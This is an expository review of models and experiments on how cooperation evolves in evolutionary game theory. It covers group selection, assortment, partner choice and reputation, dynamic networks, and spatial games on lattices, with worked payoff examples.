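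Fontanari and Santos made a simpler change by giving each offspring two different parents from the same group. The offspring inherits the strategy of either parent with equal probability. In a mixed pair, the cooperator and the defector are both parents of every offspring, so the defector's advantage disappears. Pairs of cooperators have the most offspring, and cooperation takes over whenever r exceeds 1. With c = 0.1, r = 3 and half the population cooperating, the share of cooperators rises to 0.523 instead of falling to 0.477.

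In larger groups the effect is weaker but does not vanish. The most successful member cannot be both parents of the same offspring, so the other members get a somewhat better chance than their fitness alone would give them. For a lone cooperator, this raises the number of offspring by a factor of at most (2n − 3)/(2n − 4), which is 1.25 in groups of four. That can make up for a cost of 0.2 but no more. Universal defection is therefore stable if c exceeds 1/(2n − 3), however large r is. If c is smaller, rare cooperators can invade when r is high enough:

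| Group size n | Defection is always stable if c exceeds | Multiplier r needed to invade at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 92 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 445 |
| 7 | 0.09 | invasion impossible |

The multipliers required in groups of four or more are very high. With r = 29 in a group of four, a cooperator gives up a tenth of its baseline fitness and nearly doubles that of each groupmate. When c is above the limit, cooperation can still take over if it is already common enough. For example, in groups of four with c = 1, a population that starts half cooperative needs an r of about 20 for cooperation to take over.

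The result does not apply to ordinary imitation, in which an agent looks at one role model and either copies its strategy or keeps its own. For it to apply, learners would have to pick two different members of a group and adopt the strategy of either one at random, which would reduce the top earner's advantage. Successful groups would also have to attract more learners, in proportion to their total payoff. Fontanari and Santos note that group fitness plays no role when agents compare their payoffs with those of random members of the population. They suggest viruses that infect the same cell as a possible application.

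### Bacteria in small groups

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, tested repeated random grouping with living cells. They engineered two strains of *E. coli*, producers and nonproducers. Producers release a molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic in every cell it reaches. Nonproducers respond to the molecule but do not make it. They grew faster than producers in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew faster overall.

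The experiment had several rounds. In each one the researchers did the following:

1. They diluted the bacteria heavily and spread them over 288 small wells, so that each well received only two or three founding cells on average, with the exact number left to chance.
2. They let the cells multiply without the antibiotic.
3. They transferred a hundredth of each culture to a medium containing the antibiotic and let it grow for 12 hours.
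4. They pooled all the wells, measured the share of producers and used the mixture to start the next round.

Starting from 10%, producers made up more than 95% of the population after five rounds.

The number of founders per well was crucial. With an average of 2.5 founders and 10% producers, about 7 of the 288 wells should start with only producers, and in about 57 others a producer and its descendants make up an unusually large share of the culture. With an average of 20 founders, wells with only producers almost never occur. In single rounds that started from an even mixture, producers gained when wells had few founders, but with more founders the wells did not vary enough for producers to gain.

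The effect also requires the researchers to mix the wells while the more cooperative groups still have more cells. If the cultures grow until they run out of room, a well with 20% producers ends up about as full as one with 80%, and the more cooperative group no longer contributes more cells to the pool.

The experiment resembles the haystack model more than Hamilton's, because the cells divide many times before they mix. One cell in a full culture gets back almost none of the molecule it makes. But a founder's descendants can be a third or half of the cells in a well, so much of what they produce goes to each other. Random dilution and several generations together were enough to reverse the direction of selection. Since the researchers designed the strains and chose when to mix them, the result shows that the mechanism works in living cells but not how often it operates in nature.

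### Playing repeatedly with the same groupmates

A group can also stay together for several rounds of play while its members keep their strategies. If agents always cooperate or always defect, this makes little difference to average payoffs, but it stops matching noise from averaging out. In the earlier example with groups of five, playing 100 games with fresh partners removed most of the noise from a defector's average payoff. If the defector plays all 100 games in the same group, all of the noise remains, because every game has the same result.

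Lasting groups matter much more for strategies that respond to past behaviour. Suppose reciprocators cooperate in the first round and continue only as long as everyone in the group cooperated in the previous round. Each cooperator gives up 1 and provides a benefit of 3, which the other members share. If groups last 51 rounds, each member of a group made up entirely of reciprocators earns 2 per round. In any other group, reciprocators lose 1 by cooperating in the first round and then stop cooperating.

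In a very large population with a share x of reciprocators, an agent's n − 1 groupmates are all reciprocators with probability x^(n − 1). Reciprocators therefore earn more than defectors on average if

50 × 2 × x^(n − 1) > 1.

The share of reciprocators needed for them to spread increases quickly with group size:

| Group size n | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
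| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 91% |

A fully cooperative group gives each member the same payoff whatever its size, so group size matters only because a large random group rarely contains only reciprocators. Greater tolerance makes it easier for cooperation to start but also lets defectors free-ride. In groups of three, reciprocators who continue as long as at least two members cooperated can spread from about 2% of the population. But they settle at 48%, because a defector with two tolerant groupmates benefits from their cooperation in every round.

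*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) combines repeated play with groups that last for generations. Each new group descends from an old one, with more successful groups leaving more descendants, and a share m of individuals then moves to random groups. If m = 1, everyone moves and the groups are ordinary trait groups. In the paper's public goods game, cooperators contribute in the first round and continue if enough members contributed in the previous round to make it worthwhile. They only need to notice whether cooperating benefited them, so they don't have to recognise individuals or remember who defected.

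Schonmann and colleagues found that reciprocity can spread from low numbers in large groups if migration is limited, although the theory of repeated group games had predicted that it could not. When few individuals move between groups, the descendants of one cooperator occasionally make up a large part of a group by chance. Cooperation continues in those groups for the rest of the game but stops after one round in others, so cooperators lose little where they are few.

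Relatedness here is the probability that two groupmates have a common ancestor recent enough that neither line of descent has migrated since. When the benefit is three times the cost, their equation for large groups and weak selection gives these limits:

| Rounds per lifetime | Relatedness needed | Migrants per group and generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 11% | 4.2 |
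| 1,000 | 7% | 6.4 |

With a single round, one migrant per generation is enough to stop cooperators from invading, but with 1,000 rounds they can still invade when a group receives about six. Schonmann and colleagues consider hundreds or thousands of repetitions plausible for activities such as collective hunting and food sharing. Repetition reduces the assortment that cooperation needs, but even with 1,000 rounds, cooperators still need some assortment when they are rare and groups are large.

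### People in fixed and changing groups

Experimenters often compare public goods games in fixed groups (partner matching) with games in which they reshuffle the groups after every round (stranger matching). *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which people contributed considerably more with partner matching. This is what we would expect if people reciprocate, since a contribution in a fixed group can influence what the same groupmates do later.

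Most real groups fall between the two, with a few members leaving and joining at a time. Otten and colleagues studied such groups using data from Ikariam, an online strategy game in which up to 17 players share an island. Players can spend resources on their own towns or contribute to a sawmill that supplies everyone with wood. Each player can belong to up to 12 islands, and members cannot choose or exclude newcomers. The data cover about 135,000 players, 11,300 groups and 1.5 million contribution decisions over roughly a year, divided into two-week periods.

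Each additional newcomer in a period was associated with a drop of 2.7 percentage points in the average share of resources that group members contributed. Among existing members alone, the drop was 0.3 points, so most of the difference came from the newcomers.

The same players contributed an average of 14% of their resources in groups where they were new and 32% in groups where they were established. Their contributions rose with time in the group, reaching about 40% after ten periods, and became more similar to those of the other members. Otten and colleagues interpret this as newcomers learning the group's norm. Newcomers who already knew existing members from other islands contributed only 0.7 points more, so acquaintance seems to have mattered little.

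Part of the gap arises because newcomers have smaller towns, so they have fewer resources and less use for a better sawmill. Controlling for town size halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. The study is also observational, and newcomers did not arrive on islands at random. Unlike in a laboratory game, improvements to the sawmill are permanent, so a newcomer benefits from the group's earlier contributions without adding anything.

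These findings concern people who adjust their behaviour, whereas the models of Hamilton, Wilson, and Fletcher and Zwick concern strategies that become more or less common. Someone who contributes little on arrival and then gradually matches the group may be following one conditional strategy throughout. If so, that person's strategy would not have changed in an evolutionary model, even as contributions rose from 14% to 40%. The higher contributions in fixed laboratory groups likewise support the idea that people respond to their groupmates, but they are not evidence for the mechanism in Fletcher and Zwick's model, which depends on cooperators' descendants staying together.

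## Matching that favours similar strategies

In groups that last for several generations, cooperators end up together because they descend from the same founders. A rule for forming groups can also bring cooperators together, even if the agents are unrelated and each group plays only one game. In the donation game, a single number, assortment, determines whether such a rule makes cooperation spread.

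### The assortment condition

Write assortment as a = p − q, where p is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates and q the probability that a defector's partner does. A cooperator earns bp − c on average and a defector earns bq, so

πC − πD = b(p − q) − c = ab − c.

Cooperation therefore spreads if ab > c. Random pairing gives a = 0 in a very large population and the slightly unfavourable value of −1/(N − 1) in a population of N agents.

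If every agent belongs to exactly one pair, each mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, so x(1 − p) must equal (1 − x)q. It follows that p = a + (1 − a)x and q = (1 − a)x. On average, this is the same as if each agent met its own kind with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. With b = 3, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, three levels of assortment give these payoffs:

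| Assortment | Cooperator meets a cooperator | Defector meets a cooperator | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

At an assortment of 1/2, cooperators earn 0.5 more than defectors on average, whatever the cooperators' share of the population. Under the replicator equation, that share grows from 10% to 90% in about nine units of time.

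Assortment also helps cooperation in other games. In the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, an assortment of 1/3 lowers the tipping point from 67% to 33% cooperators, and at 1/2 even a few cooperators can spread. In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2, everyone ends up cooperating once assortment reaches 1/4.

For the public goods game, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, count the cooperators among an agent's groupmates. Cooperation spreads if the average count is higher for cooperators than for defectors by more than n/r − 1. If the difference is exactly n/r − 1, the two strategies do equally well. In groups of five (n = 5) with r = 3, the difference must exceed 2/3, which corresponds to an assortment of 1/6.

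Negative assortment can make cooperation fail even when contributing raises an agent's own payoff. Suppose r = 6 and every group of five contains exactly one cooperator. Each cooperator then earns 0.2, while each defector earns 1.2.

### When assortment depends on the share of cooperators

The economist Ted Bergstrom gave assortment its standard mathematical treatment in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001, published in a journal in 2003). He calls it the index of assortativity and calculates it for games between relatives. Suppose parents pair up at random and each child copies the strategy of one parent, chosen at random. Two siblings copy the same parent half the time, so the assortment between them is 1/2, however rare cooperators are.

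Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, also proves a converse. If an agent's strategy does not affect which groupmates it gets, and the game between a group's founders is a prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is the only stable outcome. To sustain cooperation, such a model must therefore change the game or introduce assortment.

Assortment can vary. In a donation game everyone prefers a cooperative partner, so if agents could recognise cooperators perfectly, cooperators would accept only each other and assortment would be 1. Bergstrom also considered imperfect labels, such as reputations based on partial information. In that case, agents who look like cooperators pair with each other, and those who look like defectors are left to pair among themselves.

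*Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (Sobkowicz, 2003) restates the algebra for this case. If labels are correct 80% of the time, assortment is 0.36 when half the population cooperates, but it falls to zero as either strategy becomes rare. This is because most agents who look like cooperators are mislabelled defectors when cooperators are rare, and nearly everyone meets a cooperator, whatever their label, when defectors are rare.

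With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators die out if they start below one third of the population and settle at two thirds if they start above it. Cooperation cannot survive at these payoffs if labels are correct less than 79% of the time.

Sobkowicz then lets agents consider their own strategy, so that all cooperators, including those who look like defectors, refuse anyone who looks like a defector. If the labels are accurate enough, full cooperation becomes stable, because when few defectors remain, most of them cannot find a cooperative partner. His payoff formula gives cooperators who find no partner the same payoff as if they had met a defector, so if anything it understates the cooperators' advantage.

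Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, study a rule in which each agent sees a random sample of s others and picks one with its own strategy if it can. A cooperator fails to find a cooperator with probability (1 − x)^s. A defector ends up with a cooperator only if the whole sample cooperates, which has probability x^s. Assortment is therefore

a = 1 − (1 − x)^s − x^s.

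With b = 3 and c = 1, a sample of two is enough to sustain cooperation:

| Agents in the sample (s) | Assortment when half cooperate | Share of cooperators needed | Long-run share above that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | cooperation never grows | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 21% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.998 | 4% | 96% |

Universal defection is stable for every sample size. Full cooperation is never stable, because a lone defector among cooperators has only cooperators to choose from. Under this rule, defectors pick other defectors although they would get a higher payoff with cooperators, so the rule describes a preference for similar partners better than it describes self-interest. Izquierdo and colleagues also examine a preference for different partners. With large enough samples, this preference can keep most of the population defecting even in some versions of the Harmony game,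 where cooperating gives a higher payoff against any given partner.

### Grouping by contribution

Sorting agents by what they contribute can group similar strategies without agents having to recognise them in advance. Contribution-based grouping, also called meritocratic matching, ranks all agents by their contributions, breaks ties at random, and puts agents with adjacent ranks in the same group. In *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple*, de Matos Fernandes, Flache and colleagues (2022) describe how this rule protects contributors from free-riders and gives selfish agents a reason to contribute, since contributing gets them into a better group.

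Take twelve agents in groups of four, with r = 2 and c = 1, who choose whether to contribute before the rule sorts them. Average payoffs depend on the number of contributors:

| Contributors | A contributor earns | A free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 | none present |

With ten contributors, nobody gains by switching. A contributor who stops becomes one of three free-riders and earns 0.5 instead of 0.8. A free-rider who starts contributing becomes one of eleven contributors and earns 0.86 instead of 1. This equilibrium is nearly efficient, since the agents earn 10 units in total and could earn at most 12.

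The two free-riders share the lowest group with two contributors who lost the tie-break. Any two agents could be the free-riders. With 1,000 agents, there is still an equilibrium with only two free-riders, in which 99.8% of agents contribute.

Universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor ends up in a group with three free-riders. When agents copy the strategy with the higher average payoff, contributing spreads from three contributors up to nine or ten, but it dies out if only one or two agents contribute at first.

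### Leaving after a defection

Agents can also create assortment simply by leaving partners who defect. Suppose that strategies change much more slowly than partnerships, and that each round works as follows:

1. Agents without a partner pair up at random.
2. Every pair plays the donation game.
3. If either partner defected, the pair splits up and both agents return to the pool.
4. Pairs of cooperators stay together, except that one in ten splits up for some outside reason.

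Two cooperators who meet stay together and leave the pool, while defectors return to it after every round. If half the population cooperates, 34% of all agents eventually start each round in a lasting cooperative pair. The other 66% are in the pool, where only 24% are cooperators. Defectors therefore meet cooperators 24% of the time, while cooperators meet each other 76% of the time, counting both new and lasting pairs. Assortment, the difference between these two rates, is 0.52, even though agents in the pool are paired at random.

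How long cooperative pairs can last determines whether this is enough. With b = 3 and c = 1, the results are:

| Average length of a cooperative pair | Share of cooperators needed | Long-run share above that point |
|---|---|---|
| under 4 rounds | cooperation never grows | 0% |
| 5 rounds | 25% | 75% |
| 10 rounds | 9% | 91% |
| 100 rounds | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Some defectors always survive because, when they are rare, the pool consists mainly of cooperators whose partnerships ended for outside reasons, and a defector can exploit a new cooperator in almost every round. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, cite an earlier model in which keeping only cooperative pairs together also led to a stable mix of cooperators and defectors.

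Agents in this example lose no payoff when finding a new partner. If they had to wait a round before rematching, defectors would lose more than cooperators because defectors change partners more often. Efferson, Roca and colleagues, in *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, study migration as another way for cooperators to limit their exposure to defectors.

### Playing only with agents of similar reputation

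Agents can also use past behaviour to avoid some partners before playing. In *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (Chen, Schick and colleagues, 2012), every agent has a reputation between 0 and 1. Each agent considers a random sample of the population and plays those whose reputations are within a fixed tolerance of its own. Its new reputation is a weighted average of its old one and the share of the sample with which it has just cooperated. Agents then compare payoffs with anyone in the population.

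Reputations are random at first, but those of defectors soon fall towards zero. Cooperators who find enough partners keep higher reputations, play mainly with each other, and earn more.

Cooperation does best when tolerance is moderate. If agents accept everyone, the model becomes a well-mixed population and defectors win. If agents accept almost nobody, cooperators lose too, because their reputations differ too much for them to play each other. In between, the whole population can end up cooperating if the cost is low enough relative to the benefit.

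Even then, the population stays divided into at least two clusters of cooperators who refuse to play each other. An agent's reputation depends on how many partners it has helped as well as on its strategy, so cooperators with few partners have lower reputations than cooperators with many. The share of cooperators can therefore reach 100% even though many games never take place.

### Good apples in bad barrels

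Contribution-based grouping works less well when a cooperator is already in a bad group. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues simulated 160 agents in 20 groups, with 40% of the agents being prosocial. Initially, prosocial agents cooperated with probability 70% and the others with probability 30%. Agents then learned from experience instead of copying each other, becoming more likely to repeat actions that had worked well for them and to cooperate when their groupmates did.

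After every 100 rounds, agents could leave groups that were too uncooperative for them. The most cooperative groups filled their vacancies first, with the applicants who seemed most cooperative.

If groups judged applicants by how cooperative their previous group had been, prosocial agents cooperated much less than when groups had full information about individuals. A prosocial agent in a bad group learned to defect to avoid exploitation, and the group's poor record then kept the agent out of better groups.

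The comparison does not isolate the effect of information, because with full information the model also sorted agents by their first decision, while in the other case the first groups were random. In a further test, judging applicants by their own recent behaviour inside their group did no better than judging them by the group's average. The main problem may therefore be that these prosocial agents have started to defect, rather than that observers cannot tell them apart from their groupmates.

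A social network gave agents another way to show they were willing to cooperate. Agents occasionally played two-player games with their network neighbours, and a group could consider an applicant's record in these games if one of its members was close enough to the applicant in the network to know it. In a random network this made little difference, because selfish agents learned to cooperate with their cooperative neighbours and so nearly everyone had a good record.

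The network helped when ties between agents of the same type were about 1.5 times as likely as ties between different types. Selfish agents then mostly met each other and kept defecting, so their records differed from those of prosocial agents. Prosocial agents moved to better groups and cooperated more, though still much less than with full information. Selfish agents did not cooperate more.

This solution depends on agents playing with their neighbours only occasionally. In the main simulations, each tie had a 5% chance of being used per round. When that chance was 25% or more, selfish agents learned to cooperate with their neighbours even in networks of similar agents, and the records no longer helped groups choose.

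### Networks that change faster than strategies

Russell and colleagues let the network change with agents' behaviour. Each agent has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of a tie is the average of the two agents' levels. A tie between two full cooperators has strength 1, one between a full cooperator and a full defector has strength 1/2, and two full defectors have no tie. The network adjusts so quickly that the ties always match current behaviour. Agents play their neighbours in proportion to tie strength, add up their payoffs, and move towards the levels of neighbours who earn more.

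Suppose half the population cooperates fully and the other half defects, with b = 4 and c = 1. Averaged over all possible neighbours, the ties and payoffs are:

| Strategy | Ties to cooperators | Ties to defectors | Total payoff | Payoff per unit of tie strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Defector | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Assortment as defined here is negative in these networks, although the paper calls them assortative. Two thirds of a cooperator's games are with cooperators, compared with all of a defector's. Cooperators do better only because they play three times as many games as defectors and agents compare total payoffs. If agents compared average payoffs per game, defectors would win easily.

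When half the agents cooperate, cooperators earn more in total if b exceeds 3c. More generally, their share of the population must exceed c/(b − c), which for c = 1 is 33% with b = 4 and 25% with b = 5. Once all agents have similar levels of cooperation, a slightly more cooperative agent also earns more in total if b exceeds 3c. In a network where all ties are equal and permanent, b has no effect and cooperation declines.

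Some of the increase in cooperation occurs regardless of payoffs, because agents are also more likely to learn from neighbours with whom they have strong ties, and cooperators have the strongest ties. Even at β = 0, a population that starts half cooperators and half defectors converges to a cooperation level of 0.61 instead of 0.5.

Without random changes, the population always converges to a single level of cooperation, which cannot exceed the highest level at the start. Small random changes let agents discover higher levels. In the numerical results with b at least 3c, the population then gathers around 0.8 whatever the selection strength, while with equal and permanent ties it gathers near zero. The evidence for the cooperative outcome is numerical, because Russell and colleagues' proof that a stationary distribution exists requires random changes with a variance more than 400 times as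 large as in these calculations.

### Does assuming assortment assume the conclusion?

If a model makes cooperators meet each other, it is no surprise that they do well. This is a fair criticism of models that set assortment to 1/2 without explaining where it comes from. Fletcher and Doebeli accept that the condition does not identify a mechanism, and regard finding the mechanisms as the real problem.

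They also show that the mechanism need not involve relatives. In a thought experiment, two genes each make their carriers cooperate. An experimenter always pairs a carrier of one with a carrier of the other, and pairs defectors with defectors. Both genes spread, although no carrier ever helps another carrier of the same gene. The outcome depends on whether cooperators receive more help than defectors do, whoever provides it.

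The example in which agents leave after a defection is the best answer to the objection. Agents start with random partners and respond only to what those partners do, so assortment is a result of the model. The example with labels that are right 80% of the time assumes a link between appearance and strategy, and the modeller then has to explain why defectors do not learn to look like cooperators.

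Even the leaving rule does not explain how cooperation begins, because when cooperators are very rare they almost never find each other and assortment is close to zero. If pairs last ten rounds on average, something else must first raise cooperators to 9% of the population. Frequent mutation could do this. So could chance, which matters more in a small population, or games between siblings, where assortment does not depend on how common cooperators are.

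A modeller also cannot tell how strong the mechanism is by measuring assortment after a population has settled. At a stable mix in the donation game, cooperators and defectors earn the same, so assortment must equal c/b. In the leaving example, it is one third whether cooperative pairs last five rounds or a hundred, even though 75% of agents cooperate in the first case and 99% in the second. To compare matching rules, a modeller has to measure the assortment that each produces at the same share of cooperators.

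## Random matching compared with fixed networks

Assortment can also arise without any rule for choosing partners. On a fixed network, agents keep playing and copying the same neighbours. When a neighbour copies a cooperator, the cooperator gains a cooperating partner for later rounds, so cooperators tend to form clusters. Under random matching in a large population, the same two agents would probably never meet again.

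A square lattice, on which every agent has four neighbours, shows where a cluster is strong and where it is weak. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, agents who play all four neighbours earn these totals:

| Position | Cooperating neighbours | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside a cluster | 4 | 8 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 2 | 2 |
| Defector facing a straight edge | 1 | 3 |
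| Single defector inside a cluster | 4 | 12 |

Cooperators on a straight edge earn more than the defectors they face, so the edge can advance. Corners tend to retreat, because a cooperator there earns 2 and the defectors next to it earn 3. A single defector inside the cluster earns far more than its neighbours, who copy it until the defectors mostly face each other. If b is below 2c, even a straight edge retreats. In simulations on EvoLudo, cooperators also survive in compact clusters when the cost c is small enough relative to b, and die out when c is larger.

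### Changing only how long neighbourhoods last

Comparing a lattice with the replicator equation changes several things at once. Agents on the lattice have few partners, their payoffs depend on chance, they play against the agents they copy, and their neighbours stay the same. Only the last difference is specific to a fixed network.

Hauert and Miękisz describe a random-matching model that isolates the effect of keeping the same neighbours. It places everyone on a new random graph at every step, but keeps the game, the number of neighbours k and the update rule of the fixed network. Any cooperation that disappears with the reshuffling was therefore due to lasting neighbourhoods.

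A fixed random graph is intermediate between random matching and a lattice. Agents keep the same neighbours, but the graph lacks the short loops of a lattice, where two neighbours of an agent often share another neighbour. With k = 4, *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* found more cooperation on a square lattice than on a fixed random graph in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Short loops, as well as lasting neighbourhoods, can therefore help cooperators.

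### When b/c must exceed the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a simple condition for the donation game on a fixed network. Under weak selection, and in a population much larger than k, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

A single cooperator is then more likely to take over a population of defectors than a mutant whose strategy doesn't affect payoffs, and a single defector is less likely than such a mutant to take over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare and equally likely in either direction, the population consists entirely of cooperators more than half the time.

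The condition applies to death-birth updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives a social interpretation, in which a random agent decides to change its strategy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies in proportion to their fitness.

The simplest example is a ring, where each agent has two neighbours (k = 2). Suppose a long row of cooperators borders a long row of defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1. The four agents nearest the border earn:

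| Inner cooperator | Edge cooperator | Edge defector | Inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the border can move in two ways:

- The edge defector dies. The edge cooperator, with 1, competes for the place against the inner defector, with 0.
- The edge cooperator dies. The inner cooperator, with 4, competes for the place against the edge defector, with 3.

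The cooperator has the better chance both times, so the row of cooperators tends to grow. In general, each comparison favours the cooperator if b exceeds 2c.

Birth-death updating reverses the order. An agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The border now moves only when one of the two edge agents reproduces. The edge defector earns 3 and the edge cooperator 1, so the defectors tend to advance. Raising b doesn't help the cooperators, because each edge agent receives b from one cooperator and the defector's lead stays at 2c.

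Pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, the rule in most of the models above, has the same problem on the ring. An agent can change strategy only by comparing itself with a neighbour across the border, and that comparison favours the defector.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied a rule by which an agent either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Under this rule, cooperation spreads only if b/c exceeds k + 2, which is 4 on the ring. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation therefore spreads on the ring under death-birth updating but not under this rule.

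### What a lasting neighbourhood is worth

An approximation that tracks pairs of neighbouring agents extends the ring result to networks where each agent has more neighbours. When a cooperator and a defector compete, each has k − 1 neighbours besides the place they compete for or, if they are neighbours, each other. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among these k − 1 neighbours than the defector has, which gives it an extra benefit b. Reshuffling removes this advantage because both competitors then draw their other neighbours from the same population.

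Combining this with the effect of playing against one's own competitor gives four cases. The numbers are the cooperator's total payoff minus the defector's, for b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4.

| Update rule | New random graph at every step | Fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth (competitors do not play each other) | −kc = −4 | b − kc = +1 |
| Birth-death or pairwise comparison (competitors play each other) | −kc − b = −9 | −kc = −4 |

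A fixed network improves the cooperator's position by b in both rows. This can be enough to put the cooperator ahead under death-birth updating, but under the other two rules it only offsets the benefit the cooperator gives its competitor, so selection still favours defectors.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the death-birth condition in simulations with 100 and 500 agents, on rings, lattices and several kinds of random network, with up to ten neighbours per agent on average. They ran each case a million times. Cooperation needed a b/c slightly above k, and the gap was smaller in the larger population. The condition was least accurate for networks where agents had many neighbours on average and the number varied widely between agents.

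Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that, under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, however cooperators and defectors are arranged at the start.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers rules under which payoffs affect who dies instead of who reproduces. Under these rules, birth-death updating gives the condition that death-birth updating gave before, and death-birth updating gives the condition for a well-mixed population. Whatever the order of birth and death, the network helps cooperation when the agents who compete are not the ones who play each other.

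Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, considered the strict order of events in both models artificial, since natural populations do not alternate one birth with one death. They used death-birth updating in a share δ of steps and birth-death updating in the rest. The pair approximation then gives the condition b/c > k/δ for cooperation. On a lattice with four neighbours, an even mixture requires b to be more than eight times c. Only pure birth-death updating rules out cooperation however large the benefit, so even a small share of death-birth updating overturns that result, though the required benefit is very large when δ is small.

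These conditions hold for weak selection. Under stronger selection, clusters have straighter edges and cooperators can also survive with pairwise comparison, as the lattice payoffs at the start suggest. The amount of randomness in copying that most helps cooperators depends on the lattice. Perc and colleagues report that in two-player games on square and honeycomb lattices, cooperators survive the strongest temptation to defect when randomness is intermediate. On lattices with overlapping triangles of neighbours, cooperators do best when agents almost always copy the higher earner.

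### The snowdrift dispute

Researchers long thought that spatial structure often harmed cooperation in the snowdrift game. Hauert wrote in a 2007 chapter, *Evolutionary Dynamics*, that such structure tends to be harmful and may eliminate cooperation altogether, although cooperators persist when interactions are random. Hauert and Miękisz later traced much of this conclusion to the choice of reference population.

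Neighbours who compare payoffs also play each other, which lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. The random-matching model includes this effect but the replicator equation does not, so random matching is the fairer reference for fixed networks.

The pair approximation shows how the two comparisons come apart. With b = 4, c = 2 and k = 4, suppose a share x of the population cooperates. Apart from its competitor, a cooperator has on average 1 + 2x cooperating neighbours and a defector has 2x. Over all four games,

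the cooperator earns 3(1 + 2x) + 2(2 − 2x) + 2 = 9 + 2x, and the defector earns 4 × 2x + 4 = 4 + 8x.

These are equal at x = 5/6, so 83% of agents cooperate on the fixed network. Repeating the calculation for other costs gives:

| c/b | Replicator equation | Random matching, competitors play each other | Fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% | 83% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 17% | 50% |
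| 0.8 | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The network increases cooperation relative to the replicator equation when c/b is low and reduces it when c/b is high, but it never reduces cooperation relative to random matching. At c/b = 0.8, for example, playing against competitors eliminates cooperation, and keeping the same neighbours restores about half of the lost cooperation.

Hauert and Miękisz found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each, under weak selection and pairwise comparison. On a 100 × 100 lattice, the share of cooperators fell below the replicator prediction at high costs but stayed above the share under random matching in which competitors play each other. On a fixed random graph, the shares lay between those on the lattice and the replicator prediction, so short loops strengthened the network's effect both where it raised cooperation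 and where it lowered it.

Under death-birth updating, the replicator equation is the right reference, because competitors rarely play each other. Compared with this reference, the lattice increased cooperation at every cost level in further simulations. Using the pair approximation, Zukewich and colleagues proved more broadly that, under weak selection and for any mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating, population structure never inhibits cooperation in any of the social dilemmas they studied. They note that population structure can still inhibit cooperation under strong selection or other update rules.

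### Public goods games on lattices

In the usual lattice version of the public goods game, each agent forms a group with its four neighbours and also belongs to the group around each of them, so it plays in five groups of five. Its contributions reach twelve other agents, but it can copy only its four neighbours.

Overlapping groups can protect cooperators at values of r well below 5, the threshold for random groups. Suppose a straight edge separates a large area of cooperators from a large area of defectors, and contributing costs 1 per group. Counting repeats, a cooperator on the edge has 18 contributors across its five groups, and the defector it faces has 7. The cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5 and the defector earns 7r/5, so the cooperator earns more if r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.3. Corners and defectors inside the cluster make survival harder than this calculation suggests.

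Shared groups also reduce the differences between lattices. Perc and colleagues report that on every lattice they review, cooperation in these games does best when there is almost no randomness in copying, because membership in the same group links agents who are not neighbours. They recommend large simulations, with 200 to 1,600 agents along each side and at least 10,000 to a million rounds, because cooperators in a small lattice can die out by chance.

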